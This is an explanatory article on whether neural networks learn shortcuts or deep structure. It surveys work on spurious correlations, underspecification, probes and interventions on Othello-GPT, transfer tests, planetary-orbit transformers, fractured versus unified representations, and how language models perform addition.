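# Do neural networks learn only what lowers the training loss? Shallow and deep representations, and the training methods that favour depth

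## What a low training loss leaves undecided

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in numbers that describe an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and processes them in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step. The last layer gives an answer, such as a score for each animal the photograph might show. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The pattern of activations that encodes an input is the network's representation of that input. A feature is a property that the pattern may encode, such as the colour of the background.

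Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the training loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent does this in small steps. At each step, the training program calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts that weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Developers of large systems usually train in two stages. In pretraining, they fit the network to a huge general collection of data, often by next-token prediction, in which the network predicts each piece of a text from the pieces before it. In fine-tuning, they continue training from the resulting weights on a smaller set of examples for a particular job.

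The training loss depends only on the network's outputs and the right answers. Two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples therefore have the same training loss, however differently they compute those outputs. Researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce networks that rely on surface regularities, stored cases, or the structure that generated the data.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

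*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard thought experiment. Someone trains a network to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach because it learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

An example with two features shows why the loss allows this. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a cow's shape and $-1$ for a camel's, let $b$ be $+1$ for a green background and $-1$ for sand, and let the correct label $y$ be $+1$ for "cow" and $-1$ for "camel". A small network computes the score $z = w_s s + w_b b$ and classifies the picture as a cow when $z$ is positive. A common loss for one picture is $\log(1 + e^{-yz})$, which is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign. Suppose every training cow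 stands on grass and every training camel on sand. Then $s = b = y$ in every picture, so $yz = w_s + w_b$, and the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights. If we swap the backgrounds, $b = -y$ and $yz = w_s - w_b$.

| Rule | $w_s$ | $w_b$ | Loss on training pictures | Loss with swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Background only | 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 4.018 |
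| Both equally | 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.693 |

The background rule gets every swapped picture wrong, and the mixed rule scores zero on them, so its answer is no better than a coin toss. The three rules would still tie on more training pictures of the same kind. They would also tie on the usual held-out test set, a random share of the same collection that the developers keep out of training, because $s = b = y$ there too.

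When the data allow several conclusions, the outcome depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is what it tends to conclude about unseen cases. In this example, gradient descent starting from zero changes both weights equally and ends with the mixed rule. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) includes a version of the problem in which the numbers for the animal are a hundred times smaller than those for the background. If the two-feature network's inputs are scaled the same way, the shape input is a hundred times smaller and its weight grows a hundred times more slowly, so the background ends up contributing ten thousand times as much to the score. Scale is only one such influence, and much of the literature concerns simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple features before, or instead of, complex ones.

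Real collections contain exceptions, and there the shape rule has a lower loss. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. This difference suggests that grass is incidental, but a developer who pools and shuffles the two sets loses that evidence.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that a commercial recognition service labelled a cow in a pasture with 0.99 confidence, but did not include a cow label in its top five for cows by the sea. Their main experiment used pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier mislabelled 19% of new pictures from camera sites it had trained on and 41% from other sites in the same region, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%, so the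 surrounding scenery does not explain the whole gap.

### Shortcuts, memorised cases and deep structure

The background rule is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but fails once an incidental regularity in the data disappears. Deep structure is the rule or state that generated the data and still holds in new conditions, which here is the animal in front of the camera. "Deep" in this sense does not refer to the number of layers, which is called layer depth. Memorisation is a third case, as in a table that lists every training photograph with its label. Such a table makes no training errors but cannot label a new photograph.

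In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues sort the rules a network can learn by the tests they pass. Rules that only memorise the training cases fail on held-out examples. Shortcuts work on held-out examples but fail on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training data. The intended solution works on both. Their demonstration uses small pictures of stars and moons, with the stars always at top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A network could tell them apart by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A three-layer network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same small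 filters across the whole image.

Geirhos and colleagues admit that the intended rule depends on what people want from the system. Someone mapping habitats, for example, would want the network to respond to the grass rather than the cow.

### Four questions about one network

"Has the network learned what a cow looks like?" combines four different questions. A network could have a middle layer with two units, one equal to $s$ and one equal to $b$, and a last layer with $w_s = 0$ and $w_b = 4$.

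- What does it output? The right answer on every training picture.
- What can a researcher decode from its activations? Both features. A probe, which is a small predictor trained to read a chosen property from internal activity, would recover the animal's shape perfectly.
- What does it use? Only the background. An intervention that reverses the background unit reverses the answer, and one that reverses the shape unit changes nothing.
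- What transfers to a new task? As it stands, the network mislabels every picture with a swapped background. Refit the two last weights on a few pictures of both kinds, though, and it can label them all correctly.

A second network could discard all shape information in its first layer. Its outputs could still match the first network's on every picture, including the swapped ones, but refitting its last layer could not make it use shape. Even an out-of-distribution test of the outputs therefore does not show what a network encodes.

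Something close to the first network occurs in practice. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water scenery. They trained a network on pictures in which bird and background always matched. Its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 38.4%. When the same kinds of bird appeared on plain grey, its accuracy was 94%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. So the network had good bird features, but the scenery overrode them. Those features may have come from earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

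A second experiment addresses that worry with images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to classify: another pair of digits, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top half always matched the label in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group of mismatched images. A simple classifier fitted to the final convolutional layer could still identify the bottom half with high accuracy for digits and clothing. For cars and trucks, it did well only if the training data contained some mismatches. So a network can rely on a shortcut and still represent the harder feature, though sometimes that feature is lost. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to several vision and language tasks and found that ordinary training yields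 features highly competitive with those from methods designed to suppress shortcuts.

Conversely, it is easy to construct a program that gives perfect output without a model of what it predicts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a lookup table over move sequences can predict every next board in noughts and crosses, and that it seems unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game.

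### How the problem came into view

Psychologists knew this pattern from animals. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a colleague's recollection of rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, an apparent ability that disappeared when the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examines a task in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. A network could follow a surface rule and answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. This rule wrongly treats "The doctor was paid by the actor" as implying "The doctor paid the actor". In MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 pairs, the paper counts 2,158 cases that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the first sentence only, so a network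 could handle them with a second shortcut. The contradicting cases make up less than 0.1% of the set, and ignoring them adds very little to the average loss.

They then built HANS, a test set in which this rule or one of two related ones fails for half the pairs. Four kinds of network scored well on the ordinary test but mostly below 10% on those pairs, where guessing would give 50%. One of the four was BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained to fill in missing words. It scored 0% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. Other work had shown that the same pretrained model does well on grammatical tasks that require telling subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues concluded that it most likely had this information but did not use it for inference. They based this conclusion on the model's behaviour in other tasks and did not examine the fine-tuned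 model's activations. Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set fixed most of the failures, but did not always help with sentence types left out of the additions.

A follow-up showed even more clearly that models with similar scores on the ordinary test can generalize very differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI a hundred times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but between 0% and 66.2% on sentence pairs with the subject and object exchanged. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the copies that did relatively well on these pairs used syntactic features, while the others relied on something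 like an unordered bag of words.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general condition in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary test was a poor guide to which networks would do better on the pixelated images. The effect was smaller with other kinds of test images, and on photographs of familiar objects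 in unusual settings the standard deviation only doubled.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures in which a shortcut improves the held-out score. For instance, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and a network for diagnosing cancer came to rely on the marks. In such cases, one would expect every training run to show the same defect. With underspecification, one of the predictors that score equally well may be sound, but the training procedure has no way to select it.

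### Two intuitions about prediction

One intuition is that a network ends up with the easiest rule to learn that fits the data. Once a shortcut gives mostly right answers, little loss remains to push the weights further. In the cow example, at a loss of 0.018, the slope of the loss has fallen to about a twenty-eighth of its starting value. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) formalizes a version of this idea. Neither the next-token loss nor a reward for correct final answers distinguishes reasoning based on correlations from reasoning about causes when both produce the same output. The claim is sound, but it applies only when the outputs match, and it leaves open how often they do.

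The opposite intuition is that predicting well enough requires modelling whatever produced the data. Across enough varied data, every shortcut fails somewhere, and each failure adds to the loss. If a network sees cows on beaches, in barns and in snow, a rule based on scenery needs an exception for each new setting, while a rule based on the animal covers them all. For a network that predicts text or moves in a game, modelling the source of the data could mean learning a world model, an internal encoding of a domain's states and how they change, used to make predictions.

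Both sides can accept the arithmetic of the loss. They differ over whether realistic data contain enough cases where the rules give different answers, and over which rule is easier for a network to reach. D'Amour and colleagues analyse an epidemic model in which much depends on the data, even when the learner starts with the true equations. The model has two unknowns, the rate of transmission $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early case counts determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. Both versions therefore fit the first weeks equally well, with cases doubling about every three and a half days. The first then peaks with 30% of the population infected at once, the second with under 5%. Case counts from the period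 when growth begins to slow would distinguish them.

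## How to test whether a network has learned a structure or a set of heuristics

A network may have learned the deep structure of its domain or a collection of heuristics, rules of thumb that each give the right answer in a limited range of cases. To find out which, researchers can test it on cases where the two would give different answers. They can also look inside the network, or train it further and see what it learns quickly. The main methods are probes, interventions and transfer tests.

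Much of this work uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the middle. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists the squares in the order they were played but doesn't record the discs' colours. Finding the legal moves from a transcript therefore requires working out each disc's current colour from all the moves so far.

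In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue such transcripts. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, predicts the next item in a sequence by combining information from all earlier points. Othello-GPT never received a picture of the board or a statement of the rules, but it learned to produce legal moves with high accuracy.

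### Probes

To build a probe for Othello-GPT, a researcher runs the model on many games and records the activations of one layer after each move as a list of numbers $a$. Replaying the games gives the true boards. For each square, the researcher then fits three scores,

$$s_c = w_c \cdot a + b_c,$$

one for each possible content $c$ of the square, and takes the highest score as the answer. This is a linear probe, because each score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Only $w_c$ and $b_c$ change during the fitting, while the model's own weights stay as they were. The researcher then tests the probe on new games.

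Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that non-linear probes, which are themselves small networks, recovered the board state better than linear ones. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced the labels "black", "white" and "empty" with "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes could recover the board state.

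The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is about to move and $-1$ when White is. The disc is black when $mt = +1$. Suppose the activations contain $m$ and $t$ as separate numbers. A linear probe can read $m$, but no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ has the same sign as their product in all four cases. A linear probe for colour therefore fails, even though $m$ and $t$ together determine the colour. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, count this as a weakness of probes, since two equivalent descriptions of the same board can give different results.

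Successful probes can also mislead, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set two conditions. First, the probe must be simple. A powerful enough probe could reconstruct the whole game from any record of the moves, so its success would show only that the model had retained the moves. Second, the property must not be equally simple to read from the input. If $a(x)$ stands for the activations on input $x$ and $g$ for the probe, the network has learned the property only if no function $k$ as simple as $g$ gives $k(x) = g(a(x))$ on every input.

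Othello illustrates the second condition. Discs never leave the board, so a square holds a disc exactly when it appears in the transcript or is one of the four in the middle. A linear probe on the list of moves could therefore identify every empty square, and only the colours of the discs test whether the model has computed anything. The same problem affects claims about language models. A linear probe can roughly recover many facts about society and geography from counts of which words occur near each other. If a researcher decodes a map from a language model's activations, the result means little until someone has tried the same probe on those counts.

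We also can't tell much about how well a model performs from a probe's accuracy. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello models of several sizes on more than 20 million simulated games. The smallest had a single layer with a single attention head, the part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier positions in the sequence. It chose legal moves about 95% of the time, while the larger models did so over 99% of the time. Yet probes on the first layer worked about equally well in models with one, four and eight layers.

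### Interventions

A probe may detect a property that plays no part in the network's output, as with the bird features that the scenery overrode. The case is less clear for a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. The activity of one unit predicted the reviewer's sentiment as well as the best methods of the time. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat that unit as a model of the writer's state of mind, but note that a later paper questioned its role in the network's predictions.

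An intervention addresses this directly. Suppose a linear probe has weights $w_{\text{mine}}$ and $w_{\text{yours}}$ for some square. While the model processes a game, the researcher replaces the activations $a$ with

$$a' = a + k\,(w_{\text{mine}} - w_{\text{yours}})$$

for some positive number $k$, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. According to the probe, the disc on that square has changed hands. This makes some moves legal that were illegal before, and the reverse. If the model uses the encoded board, its predictions should now fit the edited board and no longer the real transcript. Li, Hopkins and colleagues could steer the model's moves in certain situations with an intervention of their own. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg reported accurate control with vector arithmetic of this simple kind.

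These results are good evidence that Othello-GPT uses an encoded board to choose moves, even though the training loss scores only the next move. A failed intervention would have been harder to interpret, because the network might hold a second copy of the board that the edit didn't change. A large edit can also produce activations that never occur in normal play, and the model's response to them may reveal little about how it usually works.

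Interventions on the board also don't show how the model computes it. The post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04 and colleagues, 2024) examines this, and *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) repeats one of the rules reported there. If a player has just moved on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. In Othello, the real rule depends on who owned those discs and on whether another of the player's discs closes the line. The heuristic checks neither, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other rules have to correct it.

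Othello-GPT can therefore have both a real encoding of the board and a patchwork of rules for updating it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model requires only an encoding of states, so the patchwork is an objection to calling this a world model only if the definition is extended to cover how actions change those states.

### Learning from a hundred examples

Transfer tests measure what a network can learn from new examples. One such test is Vafa and colleagues' inductive-bias probe, which does not read activations despite its name. No inductive bias is better than another when averaged over all conceivable tasks, so the probe tests for a specific one. A model that has learned the states of some domain should generalize from a few examples with rules that depend on those states.

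Their simplest domain, the lattice, is a line with up to five positions. A sequence starts at position 1, and each item in it is "left", "right" or "stay". The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The test then works as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each state to give it the label 0 or 1.
2. Draw 100 sequences, and give each one the label of the state it leads to.
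3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these 100 examples.
4. Record the copy's answers on a common set of other sequences.
5. Do all this for 100 datasets, and compare the answers to pairs of sequences.

Write $\phi(x)$ for the state that input $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ for the model's answer to $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. Let $\mathbf{1}(y, y')$ be 1 when two answers agree and 0 when they differ. The inductive bias towards respecting state is

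$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(\hat m_D(X_i), \hat m_D(X_j)) \mid \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\right],$$

the share of same-state pairs that receive the same answer. The inductive bias towards distinguishing state is

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(\hat m_D(X_i), \hat m_D(X_j)) \mid \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\right],$$

the share of different-state pairs that receive different answers. Three imaginary learners show why the test needs both.

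| Learner | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the state and gives its label | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gives the same answer to everything | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ideal learner has a D-IB of only 0.5 because two different states get the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. (An appendix describes the scale the other way round, but it agrees that higher values mean a stronger bias towards the state.)

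Othello required an extra precaution. Two transcripts that lead to the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a model could do well just by detecting reordered moves. Vafa and colleagues therefore chose one board that is reached after ten moves and used the 210 legal orderings of moves that lead to it.

The experiments covered five kinds of network: RNNs, LSTMs, Mamba, Mamba-2 and transformers. RNNs and LSTMs are recurrent, which means they read one item at a time and keep a running summary. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that also keep a running summary. In each cell of the table, the first number is for a network fine-tuned from random weights, and the second is for one first trained to predict the next item.

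| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

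These figures are for the lattice with five positions, and scores were higher with fewer positions. Pretraining raised R-IB for every network on the lattice, and the LSTM came closest to the ideal. The transformer did worst, even though its top prediction was always a legal step, as it was for the other four networks.

In Othello, the pretrained networks' top choices were legal 99.2% to 99.9% of the time according to the paper's table, though its main text gives about 90%. Learning to predict moves nevertheless lowered D-IB, which measures a network's tendency to treat different boards differently, for all five networks. It also did not raise the transformer's R-IB.

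That conclusion needs some caution because the scores depend heavily on the size of the fine-tuning set. With 10 examples, the pretrained transformer's R-IB was 0.86 and its D-IB was 0.36. With 500, its R-IB was 0.58 and its D-IB was 0.85. The labels are also assigned to whole boards at random, so two boards that differ by a single disc may get opposite labels. A network that encodes each square separately could have trouble learning such labels, even though it would easily learn to count discs.

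Vafa and colleagues' other transfer tasks support this reading. When they fine-tuned the transformer to say which colour had more discs, its accuracy was 75.4% starting from random weights and 95.6% starting from pretrained weights. On whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board, pretraining raised its accuracy from 85.5% to 96.5%. Pretraining improved all five networks on all three tasks of this kind, so the networks had learned something useful about the board from it. Networks with better inductive-bias scores also tended to transfer better, but the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 on one task and only 0.48 on another, and the comparison covers very few networks.

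Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models group together boards with the same legal moves instead of using the full board. To check, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards that had the same legal moves and pairs that didn't. For the transformer, it was 0.46 for the first group and 0.63 for the second. D-IB was lower for the first group in every network, both in Othello and on the lattice. Part of this gap may arise because states with the same legal moves are also more similar in general. On the lattice, positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same steps, but they are also closer together, on average 1.3 steps apart compared with 2.3 for all other pairs.

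Vafa and colleagues found more direct evidence by fine-tuning models to write out the whole board. The models' boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. The models had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move, and the pretraining loss required no more than that at any single step.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also used planetary motion, a domain in which scientists moved from prediction to explanation. Kepler accurately described the planets' paths in the seventeenth century, and Newton later explained them with laws that also apply to other problems. The researchers simulated planets orbiting stars under Newton's laws and wrote each system as a sequence of positions. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million of these sequences, which contained 20 billion tokens (the separate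 items in a sequence) in total.

For new solar systems, the transformer's predicted positions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. This figure makes the transformer look a little better than it is, because planets move only a short way between observations. Repeating a planet's last position already gives a squared error more than 99.8% lower than guessing the average position on its orbit. Still, the transformer's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

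In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. These are continuous quantities, so the researchers could not simply count matching answers. They fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets whose targets were linear functions of the state, and measured how close its answers to two inputs were across the datasets:

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\left[(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j))^2\right].$$

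One study measured how similar a transformer's answers were for pairs of states, and compared this with the same measure for an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true state. The two matched poorly. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer on force values from thousands of systems and had it predict the force in others. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. The researchers looked for the law behind the model's predictions by running symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five random samples.

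| Sample | Formula fitted to the model's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | $F \propto \dfrac{r\,[1.45 + \sin(1/\sin(r - 0.24))]}{1 + m_2 r}$ |
| 2 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$ |
| 3 | $F \propto \cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Every formula leaves out at least one of the masses, and three leave out the distance. When the researchers gave the true state to a predictor that averages the two most similar known cases, the same program recovered Newton's law from that predictor's outputs all five times. A learner with the right state could therefore do the task.

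Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The results show that its force predictions do not follow Newton's law, but they are weaker evidence that it contains five other laws, because symbolic regression always returns some formula. If the predictions follow no short formula, different samples will produce different, meaningless formulas.

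A planet's mass is also hard to infer from positions alone, because it has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier star, and the force cannot be calculated without it. The researchers reduced this problem by including two known force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses within a system are constant, so only the distance remains to be accounted for. They also pretrained a separate model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose relative masses can be inferred from their motions. The fitted formula was $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, which is still wrong.

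A small test of general-purpose language models gave similar results. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's path and ten force values, without being told that these were forces, and had to fill in the remaining values. Anyone who guessed that the values fall with the square of the distance could have calculated the rest from just one of them. The models mostly did poorly, though the test covered only five solar systems and all three models date from 2025. Neural networks can avoid this failure. Another group had already recovered Newton's law of gravity with a network that had his laws of motion built in, and later work fixed the orbit transformer by changing its design.

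### Two ways to draw a skull

All these tests concern a chosen state, such as a board or a set of masses. Kumar and colleagues study more broadly how a network organizes what it has learned, by comparing two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of one pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. We can also display the activity of any unit inside the network as a picture, by recording its value at each pixel.

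The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from 15 at a time. An evolutionary program then made random changes to the networks that generated the chosen pictures. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the first network, which draws a skull, in ordinary layers without changing its calculations. They then gave a second network of the same shape random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture, which it did with no visible difference.

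In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make one eye wink. In the trained network, the units show irregular patchworks, and the image becomes symmetric only at the output. Changing a weight distorts the skull in ways that make no sense as changes to a face. The evolved and trained networks for pictures of a butterfly and an apple differed in similar ways.

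The paper calls the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what should be one regularity, and entangled because changing one aspect of the picture disturbs others. The evolved network has something close to the opposite, a unified factored representation.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the function $y = |x|$ to explain why this might matter. One network could calculate $|x|$ once and multiply it by a weight $k = 1$. Another could use a weight $a = 1$ for positive inputs and a separate weight $b = 1$ for negative ones. Their outputs are identical, but raising $k$ to 2 makes both sides steeper, whereas raising $a$ to 2 changes only the right side. The first network can therefore learn a new symmetric function from examples on one side,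 though this is a disadvantage if the new function is not symmetric. Lehman and Stanley also note that a repeating triangular wave fits the data between $-1$ and $1$ just as well as $|x|$, so there may be several possible unified representations.

The skull comparison is based on single units, but the trained network could encode symmetry in combinations of units. Kumar and colleagues tried the combinations that account for most of the variation in activity, and the patterns became only slightly more orderly. They also changed weights along random directions, which does not favour single units, and the difference between the networks remained. The trained network was still disorganized when they replaced its unusual mixture of unit types with a standard one.

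The small scale of the skull experiment is a more serious limitation. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the skull network's size as 5,477 weights, about one twenty-thousandth of the orbit transformer's. The skull network learned one picture, and every pixel of it was in the training data, so the comparison includes no test on new inputs. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on a great many skulls might lead a network to discover symmetry. The way the evolved networks were selected may also matter. Over many generations, people kept the pictures whose variations they found interesting, which might well favour networks in which small changes have meaningful effects.

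Do and colleagues tested whether gradient descent could also find the tidier organization. They kept the evolved network's wiring, randomized its other weights and retrained it, and some of the symmetry returned. They got clearer results by training a full network and repeatedly removing units that duplicated others. Three standard methods of removing weights did not have this effect, even when they left the same number of weights. The best number of layers differed from picture to picture.

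Their score is the share of weights that a researcher can change slightly while the picture remains recognizable to a vision-language model. A weight that does nothing would also pass, so the score is a rough guide. Still, the work suggests that gradient descent often produces a fractured organization but doesn't have to.

Two follow-ups by members of the original group test whether the organization has consequences. Lehman and Stanley took networks that produced the same output and repeatedly fine-tuned them on part of the input range, first towards a slightly different pattern and then back again. The unified networks lost much less of what they had learned about the rest of the range than the others did, but only when the new pattern suited their existing organization and was not too different from the old one.

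In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network that learns to compress the first network's activations, and a loss term that rewards activations it can compress well. This made activity in the butterfly network more regular. They then used the method on a transformer learning division modulo 97, which reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. Because it was tested on unseen problems, this result is better evidence than the skull example for a link between regular representations and generalization, though it still comes from a very small problem.

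For large language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mainly on inconsistent answers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but answered ten instead of nine for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They infer that GPT-3 used different procedures for different objects, though GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. A single adding procedure would make the same mistake if it received a wrong number, so evidence about the procedures themselves has to come from inside the models.

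### How language models add

Nikankin and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Kumar and colleagues describe a typical heuristic as one that applies only when the numbers fall within a certain range. They also cite Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who studied Anthropic's model Claude. When Claude added 36 and 59, one part of the calculation amounted to "about 40 plus about 50 is about 92". Another part computed the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and combining the two results gives 95.

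Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, gave an account that sounds quite different. A network can represent a number $n$ as an angle of $360° \times n/T$ on a circle, for some period $T$. It can then add two numbers by adding their angles, using identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

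With $T = 10$, the number 36 lies at 216° and 59 at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, the same point as 180°, which is halfway round the circle, so the last digit of the sum is 5. A circle with a much longer period gives the sum's approximate size. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) likewise found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines such circles with a straight line.

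These accounts are more compatible than they sound. A unit that responds to totals near 92 and a unit that responds to totals ending in 5 look like two heuristics when a researcher examines them one at a time. But their responses could also come from two circles used in a single method that works for every pair of numbers in its range. The network's mistakes should help to distinguish the cases. A set of rules that each cover a limited range should fail on particular combinations of numbers, whereas a circular method with a poor estimate of size should tend to be wrong by multiples of ten.

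Zhou and colleagues also compared pretrained models with models that learned addition from random weights. The models that started from random weights used only the long-period features, which give the approximate size, and were less accurate. Giving such a model the pretrained encodings of the number tokens restored its performance, so those encodings already contained a useful part of the structure before training on addition began.

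## Why gradient descent learns easy features first

Zhou and colleagues trained models on addition from random weights, and the models learned the approximate size of a sum but not the features that determine its last digit. Networks often learn the coarse part of a task before the fine part. For a very simple network, we can calculate exactly the order in which it learns features, and this shows what makes a feature easy to learn by gradient descent.

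### Two weights in a row

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) analysed a network with one hidden layer and no non-linear steps. Such a network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, which a single layer of weights could also do. But it learns differently from a single layer, because every path from input to output passes through two weights, and the effect of changing one depends on the size of the other.

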